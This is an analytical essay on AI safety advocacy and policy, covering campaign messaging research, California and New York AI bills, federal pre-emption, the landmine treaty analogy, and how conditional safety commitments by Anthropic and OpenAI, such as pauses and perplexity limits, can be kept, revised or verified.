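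Richard Ngo's argument for cooperation in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* also allows for blunt speech, since he recommends informing the public. He is more worried about attempts to gain control. People who think it is their job to ensure that AI goes well are tempted to control everyone who might spoil the plan. Resistance makes them more anxious, so they seek more control, which provokes further resistance. Ngo cites the open-source AI movement as one example of this backlash. On this view, a group may safely say that AI could kill everyone, but it should be careful about demanding that its friends decide who may build it.

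Leicht disagrees with Soares more directly. He thinks the safety movement's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. He also thinks campaigners might end up fighting for whatever draws a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, and neglect the risk of extinction. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replied in Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised groups of voters will shape the result. He argues that if safety experts stay out, their concerns will be left out.

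A bold public demand in 2023 drew criticism from potential allies. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a letter calling on all developers to pause training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who also work on AI's risks to society. They thought the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing. Because they objected to which dangers the letter chose, a softer letter about the same dangers might have annoyed them just as much.

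### What moves the public on AI

None of the protest experiments described here used AI groups, but researchers have tested messages about AI, and warnings of extinction do badly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested various themes on 1,063 people and found that extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

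Attendance at protests fits these results. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. A march in San Francisco the following month, where Soares spoke, drew a couple of hundred at most.

These findings don't refute Soares, because he wants to convince officials and experts who may have hours to think about the argument, while the trials measured how ordinary people reacted after a short read. The trials also tested which harm to talk about, and a group can be uncompromising about children or jobs too. A campaign could therefore speak frankly about extinction in a Senate office and lead with jobs on a poster. It would have to say both openly, or it would soon look as evasive as the guests at Soares's dinner.

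Voters support AI regulation when asked. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered 1,007 likely American voters a series of choices between mandatory safety standards and other policies, and the standards won every time. The institute favours regulation, and a forced choice reveals little about how much voters care. Still, campaigners who want a complete halt to AI may underestimate how close a demand for binding standards is to the average voter's view.

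That support could weaken if AI becomes a partisan issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and describe AI as not yet strongly polarising. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that campaigners can help to keep it that way by saying nothing in public about immigration, housing or the Middle East. It attributes the polarisation of climate policy partly to activists who took up every left-wing cause, and partly to fossil fuel companies that worked to present the issue as left-wing. Campaigners who stay silent on other issues can still make radical demands about AI, and their silence makes those demands more believable, since someone who expected an imminent catastrophe would be unlikely to spend time on unrelated causes.

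### Two California bills and one from New York

California's SB 1047, introduced by the state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, was the first major American attempt to regulate the most advanced AI models. In August 2024 Wiener compromised by accepting several changes that Anthropic had requested. For example, the state's attorney general would no longer be able to sue over poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

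A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill thought it had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if the sponsors had weakened it a little more. Soares, who had advised them to say much more about extinction, thought it had been too timid. He believed politicians had not understood what the bill was for, and pointed to remarks by Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had discussed regulation as a matter of competition with China or of protecting big technology companies.

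However, neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote in the California legislature, which passed the bill before Governor Newsom vetoed it. His stated objection was that the bill selected models by their size and training cost, and so might miss smaller models in dangerous uses. Bolder language about extinction would not have answered that objection. Soares also understates what the bill would have done when he describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual reports. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and required outside audits and a way to shut models down.

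After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener used their report as the basis for a new bill, SB 53. The bill required developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but still let them release a risky model. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

New York went through a similar process with a single bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 1047, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. In New York a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with language from SB 53. The sponsors accepted much of this, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new state office to oversee developers. Hochul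 signed the bill in December 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bars release at an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
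| Outcome | Vetoed | Law | Sent to the governor | Law |

In both states, sponsors had to drop the ban on risky releases to get a governor's signature. This favours the drafter's view over Soares's. A governor can veto a bill and leave the state with no law, and neither governor seemed to mind that outcome as much as the sponsors did. If the New York sponsors had insisted on their original text, their bill would probably have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

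But SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 to pass. It had made AI safety a prominent issue in California, and after rejecting it, Newsom would have found it awkward to reject a much milder bill that followed his own experts' advice. This would be a radical flank effect between two bills from the same senator, and it would also explain why OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 53 less strongly. Alternatively, SB 53 may have required so little that it would have passed without SB 1047, perhaps a year earlier, and nothing in the record rules this out.

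### Trading away state laws

Many developers want Congress to replace these state laws with one national rule (*federal pre-emption*). Safety groups could accept pre-emption in return for a strong federal standard, or refuse to give up the state laws whatever they are offered.

Refusing to compromise helped defeat a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban as part of a large budget bill. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. Child-safety groups and other critics said the exemptions would not work. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

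If opponents had settled for a five-year ban, they would have given up far more than they needed to. But they were in an unusually strong position. The ban's supporters offered no federal standard in return, so rejecting it left safety groups no worse off. Many Republican governors and attorneys general also opposed the ban because it would have taken power from their own states. The campaigners won the vote, but the dispute continued. In December 2025 President Trump responded by directing the Justice Department, through an executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

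The choice is harder when the offer includes a real federal standard. Suppose a campaign group values the existing state laws at 4 and a proposed federal law that would replace them at 6. Accepting the trade gains 2 if the states would not have passed anything stronger. If there is an even chance that they will soon pass laws worth 10, leaving them free to do so is worth 7 on average, and the group should refuse. If that chance is only one in ten, leaving them free is worth 4.6, and the group should accept. The answer depends on how likely the states are to act and how hard it would be to strengthen the federal law later. A group that has promised never to accept pre-emption can't adjust its position to either.

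State laws also improve a safety group's bargaining position in Washington, because the group keeps them if talks fail. A developer that faces different rules in California and New York has more reason to accept a federal standard than one that faces no rules. A group that gives up state laws for a vague promise of later federal action loses this advantage before getting anything in return.

The twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 included states' freedom to pass stronger laws in their minimum demands. By early December, Congress had three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's account that month. The coalition's firm position on state laws had become the normal one among sponsors of AI safety bills. The proposals differ on the coalition's demand for binding government standards.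 Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a draft, with one Republican backer.

None of these bills is law. The sponsors have kept safety groups on their side by leaving state laws alone, but that means not offering developers the concession they most want, pre-emption. If the bills fail for lack of industry or Republican support, the coalition will have to decide whether a pre-emptive law with strong standards would be better than another year with neither pre-emption nor strong standards.

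### The landmine treaty

Campaigners for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines faced a similar choice between a strict text and a powerful member. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that charities founded in 1992, wanted a total ban with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes. When governments met in Oslo in September 1997 to settle the text, the United States asked to keep using mines in South Korea, to keep the anti-personnel mines that protected some of its anti-tank weapons, and to delay some of its obligations for nine years.

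Other governments refused, as the campaigners had urged. The United States withdrew its proposals and stayed out. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty with the strict text intact, and the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

The voting rule made this possible. Earlier talks under a United Nations weapons convention had required consensus, so any large military power could block a ban, and in 1996 those talks produced only restrictions on mines. The Oslo conference allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. As in bargaining models where a majority can leave out whoever demands the most, the majority went ahead without the United States.

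Excluding the United States was a real loss, since Russia and China stayed out too. But an exception for Korea would have invited other governments to ask for exceptions, and each could have claimed an equally dangerous border. The ban still affected the United States, which used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades afterward and became the largest funder of mine clearance, though it had begun to limit its use and export of mines before the treaty.

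Governments that feel threatened have been less willing to keep to the treaty's strict text. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty allowed no exceptions, so they had to comply fully or leave. If it had allowed mines on one dangerous border, they might have stayed and kept their other obligations.

A strict AI treaty without the United States would probably achieve much less than the landmine ban did. A country that bans landmines makes its own fields safer even if the United States doesn't ban them, and dozens of countries made or stockpiled mines in 1997. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most advanced AI, and a system that escaped human control could harm people in every country that had signed the treaty. Campaigners could accept losing many governments to keep the text strict,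 but not the United States or China.

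## Can a safety promise bend without losing its force?

A developer that promises to slow down for safety can end up in the same position as the countries that left the landmine treaty. Suppose it promises to halt training as soon as a model passes a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Three years later a model passes, but biologists find that it only repeats what is in textbooks. Halting would then be expensive and pointless. If the developer can revise its promise, it avoids this mistake, but everyone else knows that it could just as easily revise a sound promise that had become inconvenient.

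A safety promise might bend without losing its force if it is a *conditional commitment*, a promise that binds only if stated conditions hold. The developer says in advance when it will be released from its promise, instead of deciding later. The most common condition in AI is that rivals do the same.

### How a condition can draw in a rival

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or slow down. Each would rather both slow down than both race, but would gain most by racing while the other slows down.

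| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer slows down | 6 each | First developer 1, rival 8 |
| First developer races | First developer 8, rival 1 | 4 each |

If the first developer promises to slow down whatever happens, the rival gets 6 by slowing down too and 8 by racing, so it races and the promise helps only the rival. If the first developer instead promises to slow down only as long as the rival does, the rival gets 6 by slowing down and 4 by racing, so it does better to slow down.

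The rival might also agree and then race in secret. If the first developer has a 30 percent chance of noticing and responding, cheating is worth 6.8 to the rival on average, compared with 6 for keeping its word. At 70 percent, cheating is worth only 5.2. With these payoffs, the agreement holds only if the chance of detection and response is at least 50 percent.

The rival must also believe that the first developer would race if the agreement failed. A developer can't make this threat convincingly if it thinks racing is so dangerous that it would slow down even alone. Its rival can race, knowing that the developer will slow down anyway. A reputation for uncompromising caution can therefore weaken a conditional commitment.

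### How a condition becomes an excuse

A developer that doesn't intend to slow down can make the same promise if it expects the condition to fail. Suppose it promises to slow down only if five named rivals all do, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing. There is then only about a one-in-three chance that the promise will bind it. If one of the five is a Chinese company that nobody can inspect, the developer can always say it isn't sure that company has slowed down. Two sincere developers can also wait for each other indefinitely if each has promised to slow down only after the other does.

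In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley gives an argument for carrying on while others race. He supposes that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if another company does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

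In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan models how long a mutual pause could last between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81 percent of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries. The leader therefore has only a little room to pause alone.

If both sides pause, each gains from the lower risk of catastrophe, and they can keep the agreement going as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than those gains. But their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could reach the frontier in less and less time. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being workable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Both sides could still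 end up racing, even while an agreement is workable.

These figures come from an invented scenario, so the direction of each effect matters more than the dates. For companies, the most important effect is that similar rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so they may be closer to this case.

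### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's early history shows that an unwritten promise leaves room for dispute over whether it was made. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the model of that name, reports that Dario Amodei gave the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The commentary describes this as the company's general attitude around 2022, but never a hard public commitment. Critics could therefore accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise when it released a leading model, and Anthropic could deny having made one.

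In September 2023, Anthropic made a much more definite promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not provide the safeguards for the level its next model would reach. The promise did not depend on what other developers did, although the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

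The promise changed in three steps.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | It gave itself more discretion over how to meet the required safeguards, and said it might lower them if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection |
| May 2025 | It narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that the standard no longer covered some employees who might steal a model |
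| February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause on its own whenever safeguards fell short |

The 2024 clause made a largely unilateral promise partly conditional. Anthropic said that if it used the clause, it would admit the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. That obligation makes the clause harder to use quietly as an excuse.

The 2025 change was small, but Anthropic made it about a week before announcing that Claude Opus 4 would be its first model with third-level safeguards. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the timing. Stopping a trusted engineer from stealing a model is very hard, and the original standard may have been too strict. But when a company relaxes a rule just before it has to comply, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was unreasonable or merely inconvenient. The company could avoid this suspicion by making every relaxation take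 effect a year after deciding on it, because it would not yet know which models the change would help.

Anthropic said it made the 2026 revision because tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, governments had not regulated as it had hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any one company to implement alone. It also argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

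The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a public list of safety goals, which it could revise, and regular reports on the risks of its models, some with outside review. It still said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But Anthropic would judge both conditions itself, and a company in a close race can usually find some measure by which it is not leading.

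Many critics said that Anthropic had abandoned its central safety promise. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR welcomed the risk reports but feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment to alert people. Anthropic had not become more flexible in general, since on the day the revision appeared it was also refusing to give up its two military red lines. But falling behind its rivals would have hurt it far more than losing the Pentagon's contract.

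The original policy did influence other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this happens. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. But rivals can copy exceptions too. In April 2025 OpenAI added its own clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so each company's promise then depended partly on its least careful competitor.

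### Why red lines are hard to specify

Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests is a general one. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Even so, they were split on whether to set red lines for it, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments.

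A red line precise enough to measure may no longer track the danger. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry but is too vague for an inspector to check. Inspectors could easily check a score on a coding test, but it may reveal little about whether AI could escape human control. As one researcher put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Developers have also used software to improve AI for years, so anyone writing a ban on AI that improves AI would have to decide how much improvement is too much.

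Even a well-chosen red line needs someone to verify it, which a researcher at a leading company expected to be "a nightmare". Timing is also awkward, since a line can come so early that it blocks useful work or so late that it does nothing. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Lie-Panis and colleagues found the same trade-off in rigid moral rules, which are wasteful but hard to abuse.

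Almost all the researchers supported more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Reports let governments respond to what happens, but they do not stop anything, and someone still has to decide what news is bad enough to act on. The interviews show which objections informed people raise, but not how common those objections are, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random.

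### Anthropic's delay, waiting period and release pause

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

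Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research into making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

None of these steps depended on what rivals did. Amodei's larger proposal was a law that would hold every American developer to similar rules, including an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Under such a law, no developer would have to adopt the rules before its American rivals did.

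The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Putting off pretraining by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
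| A 60 to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company will have better methods when training starts. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay, and says the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. Still, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Both views could be right, because a delay can hurt a company's competitive position without making the world much safer.

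The delay may not have hurt Anthropic at all. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have been responding to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If the announcement raised the company's value, it is weaker evidence of sincerity than a visible sacrifice would be. Anthropic decided to move more than 100 further employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. That is better evidence, because the company loses their work on new models for as long as they stay there.

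The company's recent record also affected how people received the offer. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day trading began. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be moving to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The risk of exposure would deter an outright lie, but a whistleblower would have nothing to expose if the delay was real and happened to suit the company's schedule.

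### OpenAI's proposal and the dispute over its yardstick

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they wrote they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

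The limits in this promise are designed to move, so its force depends on how developers measure capability and who decides when to move a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model gives those words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

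Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within days, Anthropic released its equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Each company could see that the other had given up some secrecy, so this small exchange avoided the problem of two developers waiting for each other.

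Kaplan nevertheless objected to basing a limit on perplexity, which measures only pretraining. It does not cover *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods.

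Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this loophole using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap left out. Regulators have already met this problem with rules based on training compute, which miss more and more of what makes a model capable, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains.

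Developers could also cheat on the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it passes any limit. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in how a company trains. Larsen et al. also warn that unused discoveries would pile up under a cap, so a company that later broke it could advance very quickly. The reward for cheating would then grow during the agreement, as in Gan's model.

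Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think an imperfect shared limit would slow progress somewhat and that developers could improve it later, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki did not say who the judge would be. Without one, each company could adjust the measure in its own favour, which would be worse than openly adjusting a promise.

### What would count as breaking these promises

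| Promise | What would break it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release pause | Releasing a new frontier model to the public before safeguards improve | Anyone can see a release, but Anthropic judges whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Anthropic's training delay | Starting the next pretraining run before January | Staff, and outside evaluators with access to the company |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a frontier-advancing model sooner to improve later models | The same people, if they agree on which models advance the frontier |
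| Amodei's statement that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI could not be built safely | Carrying on after reaching that belief | Only the people who hold the belief |
| A shared perplexity limit | Training a model past the limit before reaching the monitoring milestone | An auditor who can inspect models and training data |
| OpenAI's pledge on human control | Building superintelligence in a way that surrenders control | Nobody, until someone defines what surrendering control means |

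The release pause is the easiest for the public to check, but it does not restrict internal use. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to withhold from the public more of the systems that are best at coding and research. If they are right, the most important promises will concern models the public never sees.

Outside evaluators could therefore matter more than any change in wording. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the arrangement in September, and Amodei says the evaluators have begun work. He had explained the need for them in an earlier essay, admitting that in Anthropic's own safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company could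 check the date of a training run or a log of which model did which research, but this would reassure a rival only if the evaluator could publicly disclose a breach without the company's permission.

### Promises that must survive success

A developer may also keep a promise for years, then break it when breaking it becomes valuable enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem by asking how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who were not convinced might attack before the technology was ready.

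They identify two obstacles. One is that incentives change with power. A penalty that keeps a government honest today may look trivial once AI has given it a decisive advantage, so an aggressive government could behave well until then. In the example of the two developers, the rival kept its word if the chance of detection was at least 50 percent. If racing alone were worth 20 to it instead of 8, the required chance would rise to 87.5 percent. The other obstacle is that intentions change, because new leaders take over or the same leaders want different things once they have more power.

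A developer may sincerely promise restraint while it is one of several close competitors, then find the promise much harder to keep when it is about to take the lead. Its shareholders and directors may also have changed by then. Anthropic made its November 2026 promises less than two weeks after it acquired public shareholders, who can press for faster releases.

Patell and Guest doubt that public vows alone would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other states can punish a broken promise only if they still have some power afterwards. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure that decisive power is possible or that the United States would abuse it. A promise then only has to make an attack look worse than waiting, perhaps for just a few years, so it need not be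 perfectly believable.

They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for a country to do what it had promised not to do. A developer delaying training could do something similar by leasing hospitals and universities the chips it had reserved for its next model, with the leases running until January. It could still change its mind, but it would have to get the chips back first, and the hospitals and universities would know that it was trying.
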